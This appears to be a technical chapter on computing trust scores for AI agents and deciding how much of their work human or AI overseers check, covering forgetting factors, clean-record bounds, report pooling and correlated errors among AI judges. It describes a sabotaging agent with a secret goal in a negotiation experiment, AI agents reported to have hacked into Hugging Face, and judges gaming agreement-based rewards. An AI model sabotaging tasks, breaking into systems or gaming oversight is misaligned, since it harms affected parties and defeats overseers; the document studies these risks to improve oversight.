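Jøsang and Ismail ran simulations with forgetting factors of 0.7 and 0.9. For a team that reads 100 changes a week, a factor of 0.95 per change would make the score depend mostly on the last day's work. Jøsang and Haller instead apply the factor once per period. If the team multiplied its counts by 0.95 once a week, the record could reach a weight of 2,000 outcomes, and the highest possible score would be 0.9995. An overseer who copies a forgetting factor from a published system therefore needs to know whether it is applied per outcome or per period.

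### When forgetting helps

ElSalamouny and colleagues studied when a score with forgetting is accurate. They modeled the agent as a hidden Markov model: the agent switches at random between several internal states, each with its own success rate, and the overseer sees only the outcomes. They then derived a formula for the expected squared difference between the score and the agent's actual chance of success on the next task.

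In their main example, the agent has four states with success rates of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The table shows the square root of their formula's result for this agent after a very long record, so each figure is a typical error in the score.

| How long the agent stays in one state, on average | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | No forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 outcomes | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 10 outcomes | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
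| 100 outcomes | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 outcomes | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| For ever | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Forgetting old outcomes makes a trust score less accurate if the agent never changes state, because its whole record is still relevant. It also does harm if the agent changes so fast that its current state doesn't help predict its performance on the next task, because only its long-run average is then useful. Between these extremes, forgetting helps a great deal, but the best forgetting factor depends on how often the agent changes. A factor of 0.95 works well if states last 1,000 outcomes and badly if they last 10.

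ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly rare, and that the choice of factor remains "highly sensitive and critical". They cite an earlier suggestion to set λ to 1 − 1/m, where *m* is roughly the number of outcomes over which behaviour stays the same, but note that it included no method for estimating *m*. They prefer to model the hidden states directly.

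Their analysis assumes that the agent can always return to any of its states. A vendor that replaces a model usually does not bring the old one back, so it is more natural to treat an AI system's changes as permanent. When the team knows the date of a change, starting a new record is better than forgetting, because even a few weeks of fading leaves the old system's outcomes in the new system's score. Forgetting is a fallback for changes that nobody announced or detected.

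### Counting failures more heavily

Some models give each failure more weight than each success, so that a score falls faster than it rises. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, do this for teams of language-model agents, to guard against an agent that behaves well until it has earned dangerous permissions. Their rule keeps a running total for successes and one for failures, multiplies both by a forgetting factor at each step, and adds 1 for a success or a larger number *w* for a failure. The score is the success total divided by the sum of the two. For an agent with a true success rate of *p*, it settles around:

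p / (p + w(1 − p))

When failures count triple, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and one that succeeds 30% of the time scores about 0.13. Nipu and colleagues describe this weighting as conservative, since the score never settles above the true success rate. But the score is no longer the probability of success. An overseer who reads 0.75 as a probability expects 25 bad changes in every 100 when only 10 are bad, and will check far too much.

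A higher threshold could also replace the penalty. Forgetting shrinks both totals at the same rate, so once the starting values have faded, the penalised failure total is exactly *w* times the ordinary one. With *w* = 3, the penalised score is above 0.75 exactly when the ordinary score is above 0.90. A team could therefore get the same decisions by keeping the ordinary score and raising its threshold from 0.75 to 0.90, and could still use that score for other purposes, such as estimating how many faults will get through. In Nipu and colleagues' full system, the penalty can have further effects because the scores for several aspects of an agent's behaviour feed into a combined one.

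Giving failures extra weight also distorts measures of certainty. If failures count triple, a record of 45 successes and 5 failures becomes 45 and 15, so the beta model treats 50 outcomes as 60. The 95% range for the true success rate drops from 0.79–0.96 to 0.63–0.84, which excludes the 0.90 that reviewers observed. A separate score for serious faults accounts for severity without this distortion.

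### What a spotless record proves

A score of 0.95 is enough for many tasks, but for a few, such as changes that could delete customer data, the overseer wants evidence that failures are extremely rare. The best possible evidence is a long record with no failures, and the overseer can use the beta model to calculate how long that record has to be.

After *n* successes and no failures, starting from a uniform prior, the curve for *p* has a height of (n + 1) × p^n. The area below 1 − x, which is the probability that the failure rate exceeds *x*, is (1 − x)^(n+1). To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below *x*, the overseer needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

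(1 − x)^(n+1) ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* + 1 ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *x*). For small *x*, the right-hand side is very close to 3/*x*. If *x* is 1 in 10,000, *n* has to be at least 29,955 clean trials. The reviewing team, reading 100 changes a week, would need nearly six years. If there were one failure, the total would rise to about 47,000.

Even that standard may be too low. The agent submits about 15,600 changes a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would give a 79% chance of at least one failure each year. A rate of 1 in a million would reduce the chance to under 2%, but demonstrating that rate would take 3 million trials without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to a target of 1 in a billion, which requires 3 billion runs.

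The calculation also assumes that every recorded success was real. If the judge passes 30% of bad work, 30,000 clean verdicts show only that failures the judge would catch are rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the bound on all failures is about 1 in 7,000.

Repeated or related trials are a more serious problem. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had AI models read the official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs on substances with more than one statement. They used a range of priors instead of one and got estimated failure rates from 0.0003 to 0.026, so the choice of prior can change the estimate almost a hundredfold when a clean record is this short.

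Those 70 runs also covered only seven substances, ten times each. A model that reads a page correctly once will probably do so again, so the runs provide much less information than 70 separate pages would. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the range for the model's failure rate across the whole task widened from 0.0005–0.036 to 0.004–0.335. An agent's changes to one codebase may be similarly related, particularly if many are routine updates of the same kind.

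Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor allows for correlation and always takes the most cautious view consistent with some plausible prior beliefs, a growing run of successes eventually lowers confidence that the system meets its target. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that independence fails for language-model agents in particular, because each step depends on the text that came before it. This is a strong objection to treating the steps within one task as independent trials. The objection is weaker for whole tasks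 that start afresh, although these still share the same model and its weaknesses.

A clean record on single attempts may also be weak evidence about a long series of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of dangerous capabilities in which a developer splits a harmful task into milestones and checks whether an agent can pass each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If any failure sends it back to the beginning, this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

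### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades before language models. Civil aircraft rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this standard is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They argue that nobody could show that a complex program met the standard.

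They start with testing. Suppose a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing and the assessor brings no useful prior knowledge. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of surviving for another period at least as long as it already has. To expect a 50% chance of it surviving another billion hours, the assessor would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

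A stronger prior reduces the amount of testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong it has to be. In one of their examples, a program is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. An assessor can conclude that the program meets the requirement only if they believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting that long, so nearly all of the conclusion comes from the prior.

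Littlewood and Strigini then consider where such a strong prior could come from, starting with the developer's history. If a development method has produced an adequate system in each of ten earlier projects, the beta formula gives a probability of 11/12 that it will do so again, or an 8% chance of failure. This calculation assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Redundant versions of a program help less than expected because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence improves confidence, but they do not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

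Readers often took the paper to set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say the limit instead depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so much of the doubt had shifted to whether the test environment and the method of judging results were correct. Both points apply to AI agents. A team that runs an agent on a million synthetic tasks must still show that the tasks resemble real work and that the automated judge catches the faults that matter.

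### Using other evidence without inventing a prior

Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use other evidence while allowing for its vagueness. The founding paper, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), starts from the observation that experts can rarely describe a whole prior distribution but may be able to defend one statement about it. Based on design reviews and earlier products, an expert might say, "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

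Before any testing, the worst case puts the 99% exactly at 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The expert must then assume a failure probability of:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

This is 21 times the rate in the expert's statement, because the expert's small doubt accounts for most of it. But a single success rules out a system that always fails, and longer runs of success make frequent failure less likely. After 50 clean trials, the worst-case figure falls to 0.000573. A uniform prior updated on the same 50 trials gives an estimate of 1/52, or about 0.019, which is more than 30 times higher.

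The method's worst-case figure never falls below 1 in 2,000, however many clean trials follow, because the expert has given no reason to think the true rate is lower. Bishop and colleagues show that the figure can fall further if the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults at all. That can be reasonable for a small program with a formal proof, but not for a language model writing software. Bishop and colleagues distinguish a simple system that may be perfect from a complex one that will certainly fail at some point.

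Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach to records that contain failures and to predictions about many future trials. They stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. So an overseer with a safe figure for the next change cannot multiply it to get a safe figure for the next 1,000, and has to find the worst case again for those 1,000 changes. Their main results assume independent trials, and they report that small departures from independence can make a considerable difference.

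This approach, which Littlewood co-authored, only partly answers Littlewood and Strigini. The expert has to justify one or two numbers instead of a whole curve, which keeps convenient assumptions about the rest of the curve from entering the calculation. But those numbers still need evidence. Someone has to explain why 99% confidence in 1 in 2,000 is reasonable for this agent on this task, and a vendor's assurance or a good benchmark score would not be enough.

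Engineers have had more success when they required less of the software. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands for the software meant to shut the reactor down safely. The regulators settled for 1 in 1,000, partly because a separate, simpler hardware system could do much of the same job. Later testing supported this weaker claim. The reviewing team could similarly deny the agent permission to delete customer data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that proof can also reduce the testing needed. If a team can prove that failure is impossible except in one situation in every thousand, it needs about a thousandth as many failure-free trials, provided that it draws all of them from the situations where failure is still possible.

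Forgetting old outcomes prevents a long spotless record from proving a very low failure rate. With a factor of 0.95 per outcome, a perfect agent's record never counts for more than 20 outcomes, which can show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 13%. For the record to count for 30,000 outcomes, the factor would have to be about 0.99997, which is hardly forgetting at all. An overseer who wants both early warning and a firm bound should keep two calculations, one that forgets and one that counts every outcome since the system last changed. The second is still limited by how long the system lasts. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, and reviewers read all 300 changes a week and find no faults, the team will have about 7,800 outcomes by the time the model is replaced, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 2,600.

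## Combining reports from other overseers and other AIs

Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean outcomes, far more than the reviewing team can collect before its vendor replaces the model. Four teams of the same size, each reading all of its agent's changes, could collect that many in six months by pooling their records. Other people's reports also help with tasks that one team rarely sees. But the team did not observe the reported outcomes itself, so it has to decide how much weight to give each report.

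### Adding up the counts

The simplest method is to add everyone's counts. Suppose the team has read only five of its agent's database migrations and found four good and one bad. Two other companies use the same agent. Company A reports 90 good migrations and 10 bad ones, and company B reports 30 good and 20 bad. The total is 124 good and 31 bad, so the score rises from 0.71 to 125/157 = 0.80, and the 95% range for the true rate narrows from 0.36–0.96 to 0.73–0.86.

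Teacy and colleagues show that this gives the same answer as if the team had seen all 155 outcomes itself, provided that the reporters are accurate and honest, the agent behaves the same way for every company, and all the companies mean the same thing by "good". Even honest companies can easily break the last condition. If the agent's true success rate is 0.75, a lenient company that passes all good work and 60% of bad work will record 0.90, and a strict one that rejects all bad work and 20% of good work will record 0.60. Those are the rates that A and B reported, so they may disagree only because they apply different standards. A team that knows each company's error rates can correct the reports before adding them.

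The reports must also be independent, which for Jøsang and Ismail means, among other things, not counting the same feedback twice. If two websites republish company A's figures and the team adds all three copies, the score barely changes, but the 95% range based on A's data narrows from about 12 percentage points to 7, even though the team has no new evidence.

Plain addition also lets reporters give themselves more weight by claiming more outcomes. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an overseer has a record of about 820 outcomes with a score of 0.66. A report of about 400 outcomes, half of them good, lowers the score to 0.61. If the reporter instead claims about 10,000 outcomes, also half good, the score falls to 0.51.

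### Discounting a report by the reporter's standing

Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to reporters with a poor reputation. Let *R* and *S* be the team's counts of good and bad experiences with a reporter, and let *r* and *s* be the good and bad outcomes that the reporter claims. The team then replaces the claimed counts with smaller ones:

r′ = 2Rr / D and s′ = 2Rs / D, where D = (S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R

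Suppose the team has checked ten of company A's earlier reports and found eight sound and two misleading. Discounting reduces A's counts of 90 good and 10 bad migrations to 3.4 and 0.4. If company B has 20 sound reports and no misleading ones, its counts of 30 good and 20 bad migrations fall to 8.3 and 5.6. Adding the team's own five outcomes gives a score of 0.68, compared with 0.80 without discounting.

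The formula limits the effect of exaggeration, because a report can never count for more than 2R/(S + 2) outcomes. For company A the limit is four, even if it claims to have seen a million migrations. The formula also discounts honest reporters heavily. A report from a reporter with no history counts for nothing, and even after 98 sound reports and no misleading ones, a report of 100 outcomes counts for only 49.

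The discount has two weaknesses. First, Jøsang and Ismail say that highly reputed agents should carry more weight, but a good reputation for doing the work is weak evidence of skill at judging it. An AI that writes excellent code may be a careless reviewer, so *R* and *S* should come from its reports and not from its code. Second, the discount changes only the weight of a report. A's report still shows nine good migrations for every bad one, and if no other reports arrive, the team's score will move towards A's figure.

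### Weighting raters by how their reports turned out

TRAVOS addresses both weaknesses by comparing a rater's past reports with what the truster later saw. It first converts the rater's current report into a score and places it in one of five ranges, such as 0.8 to 1.0. It then collects every past case where the rater's score fell in that range and the truster then dealt with the rated party. The outcomes of those dealings determine a beta distribution, and the share of the distribution inside the range is the rater's estimated accuracy, ρ.

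The method then pulls both the mean and the standard deviation of the report towards those of the uniform prior, which are 0.5 and 0.289:

new mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)

new standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (reported standard deviation − 0.289)

Company A's report has a mean of 0.89. Suppose A gave similarly high scores to other systems, and the team later saw 20 outcomes from them. If 19 were good, ρ is 0.94, and A's 100 outcomes count for about 52. If 14 were good, ρ is 0.11, and A's 100 outcomes count for less than one. The adjusted mean also falls to 0.54, so even a lone report from an unreliable rater has little effect.

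Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace. A consumer estimated the success rates of 101 providers, spread evenly from 0 to 1, using reports from 20 sources and no experience of its own with the providers. Accurate sources reported their true records, noisy ones added random error, and lying ones reversed their scores, so that 0.9 became 0.1. They compared the results with those from a version of the beta reputation system that discards reports far from the average. They ran each setting 50 times.

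When some or all of the sources lied, TRAVOS's average error was no larger than the beta system's, and it fell as the consumer gained experience of the sources. The beta system's error stayed the same because it does not track individual sources. When all the sources lied, both systems did worse than always guessing 0.5, which gives an average error of about 0.25, but TRAVOS did better than the beta system. The beta system did slightly better when all the sources were noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each, probably because random errors cancel out.

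In another test, the consumer also used its own experience of the providers. When half the sources lied and the consumer had only ten past dealings with each source, adding their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than using its own experience alone. This did not happen with 20 past dealings. An overseer who has just joined a pool may therefore do better to ignore the pool's reports for a while.

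The simulation's conditions favoured TRAVOS because the liars lied every time and nobody's behaviour changed. The five ranges are also too coarse for good AI systems. Most reports would fall between 0.8 and 1.0, so a rater who says 0.99 when the truth is 0.85 would look accurate. The team could add a range from 0.98 to 1.0, but a rater would need 113 outcomes without a failure to reach an estimated accuracy of 0.9 in that range, compared with ten in the range from 0.8 to 1.0.

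### Passing trust along a network

TRAVOS needs the truster to have first-hand experience of each rater, but in a large network most pairs have never dealt with each other. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina therefore use chains of acquaintance in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks in which some members, or peers, handed out fake or infected files. A peer trusts those that gave it good files, trusts their opinions of others to the same degree, and so on through the network.

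Each peer *i* subtracts its bad experiences with peer *j* from its good ones, replaces any negative result with zero, and divides by its total over all peers. The resulting shares, c_ij, add up to 1, so a peer cannot gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. The global value of peer *j* is then the sum of the shares it receives, each weighted by the giver's own global value. Since the definition is circular, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats this update:

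new t_j = (1 − a) × (c_1j × t_1 + c_2j × t_2 + … + c_nj × t_n) + a × p_j

The last term always assigns a fraction *a* of trust to pre-trusted peers, whom the network's designers already know to be reliable. The values p_j sum to 1 over these peers and are zero for everyone else.

Suppose three companies swap reports on coding agents and check some of each other's. Company A has a net count of 8 sound reports from B and 2 from C, so its shares are 0.8 and 0.2. B has 6 from A and 2 from C, giving 0.75 and 0.25. C has 5 from each, giving 0.5 and 0.5. A is the only pre-trusted company, and *a* is 0.2. The update for A is then 0.8 × (0.75 × t_B + 0.5 × t_C) + 0.2, and the values develop like this:

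| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 11 and later | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

With no pre-trusted company, the values settle at 0.40 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.18 for C, so which company comes first depends on whom we trust in advance. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential because these peers guarantee that the calculation converges and stop a group that praises only its own members from absorbing all the trust. In simulations, the algorithm greatly reduced the number of fake files even when up to 70% of peers conspired. But it fails if a conspirator is among the pre-trusted, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few. For AI oversight, someone would have to agree on which auditors or public institutes to trust in advance.

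EigenTrust values are relative scores, not probabilities. They always add up to 1, so B's 0.37 would be the same if all three companies were excellent or all were mediocre. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the values don't distinguish a peer nobody has dealt with from one with a bad record. An overseer can use the values to weight reports, but cannot compare them with a required success rate of 0.95.

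*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base, with each vote weighted by a mixture of the voter's beta score and its EigenTrust value. Johnson simulated 100 simple agents, not language models, with seven types of behaviour. Precision, the share of admitted entries that deserved admission, was 0.826 for the full design and 0.791 for a majority vote. With more bad agents, it was 0.807 and 0.740 respectively. Weighting by reputation contributed 3.2 percentage points with fewer bad agents and 6.9 with more. Hiding every vote until all the agents had committed to theirs contributed more than 8 points in both cases, which suggests that keeping raters independent can matter more than weighting them well.

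### Paying for honest reports

Johnson's agents gain reputation when they vote with the eventual majority, because the system has no other way to tell who was right. This rewards agents for guessing what others will say. The judge from earlier passes 95% of good work and 30% of bad work. Suppose that judge finds a fault in work by an agent whose work is good 90% of the time. A second judge of the same kind would still pass it with probability 0.55, since the agent's work is usually good and the first judge may be mistaken. If the system pays $1 for agreement, the first judge can expect 55 cents for hiding the fault and 45 cents for reporting it.

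Peer prediction removes this temptation. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) use each report to predict what another rater will say, and pay the first rater according to how accurate the prediction was. In this example, a "pass" becomes a prediction that the second judge will pass the change with probability 0.93, and a "reject" becomes a prediction of 0.55. For a prediction *q*, the first judge receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the second judge passes the change and 1 − q² dollars if the second judge rejects it. This rule pays most, on average, when *q* matches the rater's real belief. A judge who found a fault expects 75 cents for reporting it and 61 cents for hiding it, while a judge who found no fault expects 93 cents for saying so and 79 cents for inventing one.

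Honesty is a judge's best strategy only if the other judge is honest too. If all the judges pass every change without reading it, each earns over 99 cents per change, compared with an average of 91 cents for honest work. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, address this by paying judges based on how often they agree on the same change minus how often they agree on different changes. Judges who pass everything agree equally often on both, so they earn nothing. Honest judges agree 87% of the time on the same change and 80% of the time on different changes, so they earn a small positive amount.

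The original method also requires the operator to know how often work is good and how often raters err, which is much of what the operator wants to learn from the scores. It is also unclear what would count as payment for an AI rater. A developer could use the payments as a training reward, or an overseer could send more work to raters that earn more. Either would reinforce shared mistakes, because two raters that miss the same fault agree and so receive the full payment. For a similar reason, Johnson doubts that the assumptions hold for language models with overlapping training data.

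### When AI judges make the same mistakes

Language models from different developers share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

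*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. The AI judges it tested gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a pool of judges built on one family of models would inflate that family's reputation. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best ones. If the trend has continued, today's judges share even more mistakes.

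Statisticians express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges. If *n* equally good judges have a correlation of ρ between the errors of each pair, averaging their verdicts is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation | Ten judges | A hundred judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
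| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.3, ten judges are worth fewer than three independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above about 3.3. A correlation of this size may be easy to overlook in the data. If two judges each pass 30% of bad changes, both will pass 9% of them when their errors are independent and about 15% when the correlation is 0.3.

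The effect on a decision can be large. Suppose ten such judges all pass a change from the agent whose work is good 90% of the time. An overseer who treats them as independent will put the chance that the change is bad at about 1 in 900,000. Now suppose that 30% of the time all ten give the same verdict, as if one judge had voted ten times, and that they otherwise judge independently. The correlation between their verdicts is then 0.3, and the chance that the change is bad is 1 in 71. Passes from two independent judges would be slightly stronger evidence than passes from these ten.

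Discounting and TRAVOS do not account for errors that judges share, because they assess raters one at a time. Ten judges can each have an excellent record and still miss the same faults. The team has to measure how often pairs of judges err together, for example by comparing their verdicts with an expert's grades on 200 changes. It would usually learn more by replacing seven of the ten judges with one different kind of check, such as a test suite or a human reader, than by adding another ten models.

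*Σ-Mem* builds this kind of measurement into a team of language models. A central model receives answers from three small models, one good at mathematics, one at answering questions from documents and one at code, and must choose an answer without being able to verify it. A memory stores each model's record by type of task and gives older results less weight. A separate table records which models tend to be right or wrong together. After each choice, the system gets feedback on which answers were correct and updates the memory and the table.

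The main test changed which model was reliable partway through the evidence. When 90% of the evidence fit the new pattern, the memory raised the accuracy of the weakest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 46.2% to 71.1%. The strongest, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 71.0% to 77.0%, with 1.5 points of the gain coming from the table of shared successes and failures. When the evidence was split evenly between the old and new patterns, the memory lowered accuracy, and Qwen3.5-9B fell from 68.9% to 66.0%. A record that mixes two periods can be worse than none if the overseer relies on it heavily.

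A second test used six benchmarks outside the training material and ignored the central model's judgment of the answers. Choosing a model by its remembered record gave about 60.7% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for majority voting, 57.5% for always using the best single model, and 54.9% for choosing at random. Knowing in advance which model was best on each part of the benchmarks would have given 60.8%, so the memory was close to the limit for such records. The gain over majority voting was under two points and depended on feedback about which answers were right. Accuracy fell as the share of tasks with feedback decreased, so an overseer who can verify only a few outcomes should expect worse results.

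### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Good scores help only if someone uses them well. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, an October 2026 experiment, separates the quality of the scores from how well they are used. Five language-model agents negotiated a project in 20 successive games. A deal covered five issues with four options each, and needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each game had a possible deal that satisfied all four honest agents, whose votes were enough to pass it.

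The agents carried nothing from one game to the next except a private trust score for each of the others. In one version, an agent counted each counterpart's positive and negative actions, and a program turned the counts into a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 per game. In two other versions, the language model produced the score itself, using a fixed rubric in one and its own criteria in the other. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received instructions on using them when proposing and voting. The experiment included ten runs of each condition and concentrated on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, because the other models either agreed almost every time already or often accepted deals worse for them than no deal.

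By the fifth game, honest agents ranked the saboteur last in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main setting. The language models' own scoring sometimes did better than the beta formula, but the best method varied by model. Only the beta scores identified the saboteur more than 89% of the time in every condition, mainly because the honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. Agents recorded much less negative evidence than positive, so the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close enough to the starting value of 0.5 that someone who saw only that score might have taken the saboteur for a newcomer.

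Accurate scores did not produce more agreements by themselves. These are the shares of games that ended in a deal when one of the honest agents was a hard bargainer:

| What the agents received | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Beta scores | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| Beta scores and instructions | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% | 31.0% |
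| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% | 33.5% |

For Grok, real scores and instructions together raised agreement by 23 points compared with no scores. To test whether the instructions had simply led to better scores, instructed agents were given the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. Agreement was almost as high, at 66.0%, so the uninstructed agents' scores already contained most of the information. Uninstructed agents sometimes rejected a good offer from a trusted proposer in the hope of a better one, or assumed that a deal would fail because the saboteur would vote against it.

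Gemini identified the saboteur most accurately but gained less, and in games with two hard bargainers none of its gains was statistically significant. Since the agents never exchanged scores, the experiment tested the beta formula rather than pooling. The results are still a practical warning that an AI overseeing another AI needs a rule for what to do at each score, and that the rule has to be tested with the particular model doing the overseeing.

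### A public record of AI agents' conduct

Reports pooled by a few companies could grow into a public record. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, calls for an "AI credit system" after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California could sue because it knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez worries about an agent that has its own money, rents its own servers and no longer has an owner, though nobody has yet documented one.

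Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, whose *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* explains how a record might restrain such an agent. People protect their reputations because they need jobs, loans and insurance. An AI system needs computing power, and companies that supply it to a malicious system could face liability, so they would have reason to refuse systems with bad records. The institute has an interest in this idea because it is building a registry, RNWY, which promises permanent identities that cannot change hands and scores with visible calculations.

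The argument for a public record also applies to agents that have owners. A single company may not notice a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, but the failure may be obvious when companies combine their reports. Parts of a system for doing this already exist. Digital Bytes' *ai agents now have on chain credit* describes ERC-8004, a standard on the Ethereum blockchain since early 2026, which has registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of what they did.

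Such a record could support a trust score only if it contained successes as well as incidents. A model with 50 incidents in 10 million tasks is a hundred times safer per task than one with 5 incidents in 10,000, but would look ten times worse if the record listed only incidents. The record should also identify each event, so that readers can recognise duplicate reports and related cases. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one bad outcome or as 700. If the agents ran the same model on the same kind of task and their behaviour had a correlation of 0.9, they would count as 1.1 independent outcomes.

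Readers would also need to know who made each report and what standard the rater used, so that they could discount it or correct it for leniency. Publishing the evidence behind each report would help more than publishing grades. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*, Hugging Face's chief executive wants companies to disclose what engineers asked an agent to do and what steps it took. With these records, each overseer could apply its own definition of a failure. Each report also has to name the model version, because an owner can change the model behind a permanent identity.

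Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, call the comparison with human credit scores "fundamentally incomplete". Among people, reputation informs others and also leads the person to correct their behaviour. Johnson points out that many AI agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may not know that it received a penalty in the previous round. Blocking its access works even if the agent remembers nothing, but the deterrence that Lopez's institute hopes for needs an agent that knows its record and changes its behaviour to protect it. An overseer can use the record to decide how much of an agent's work to check, whether or not the agent knows about it.

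## Setting the amount of checking from the score

A trust score tells an overseer how often a system is likely to fail, but the right amount of checking also depends on what a failure would cost, how likely a check is to catch it, and what the check costs. A check is worth making when:

failure probability × harm × detection rate > cost of the check

The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent. Rearranging gives the highest failure probability at which work can go unread:

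threshold = cost of the check / (harm × detection rate)

Suppose a bad change costs $1,000 to fix, reviewers catch 80% of bad changes, and reading a change costs $20. Reading a change is worth the cost if the chance that it is bad exceeds 20 / (1,000 × 0.8) = 2.5%. If a bad change would cost $1 million, this threshold falls to 1 in 40,000. If it would cost only $50, as a botched spelling correction might, the threshold is 50%, and reading the change is almost never worth the cost.

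The table applies the rule to several records, using the beta score with a uniform prior:

| Record | Estimated failure rate | Loss a check prevents if harm is $1,000 | Loss a check prevents if harm is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 good, 10 bad (payments code) | 26.2% | $210 | $210,000 |
| 38 good, 2 bad (test suite) | 7.1% | $57 | $57,000 |
| 480 good, 20 bad | 4.2% | $33 | $33,000 |
| 118 good, 0 bad | 0.83% | $7 | $6,700 |
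| 60,000 good, 0 bad | 0.0017% | 1 cent | $13 |

Neither of the reviewing team's own records justifies leaving changes unread, even if a failure costs only $1,000. At that cost, a record with no failures meets the 2.5% threshold after 39 outcomes, and a record with one failure meets it after 79. If a failure costs $1 million, meeting the threshold takes about 40,000 outcomes without a failure, or nearly eight years of reading 100 changes a week.

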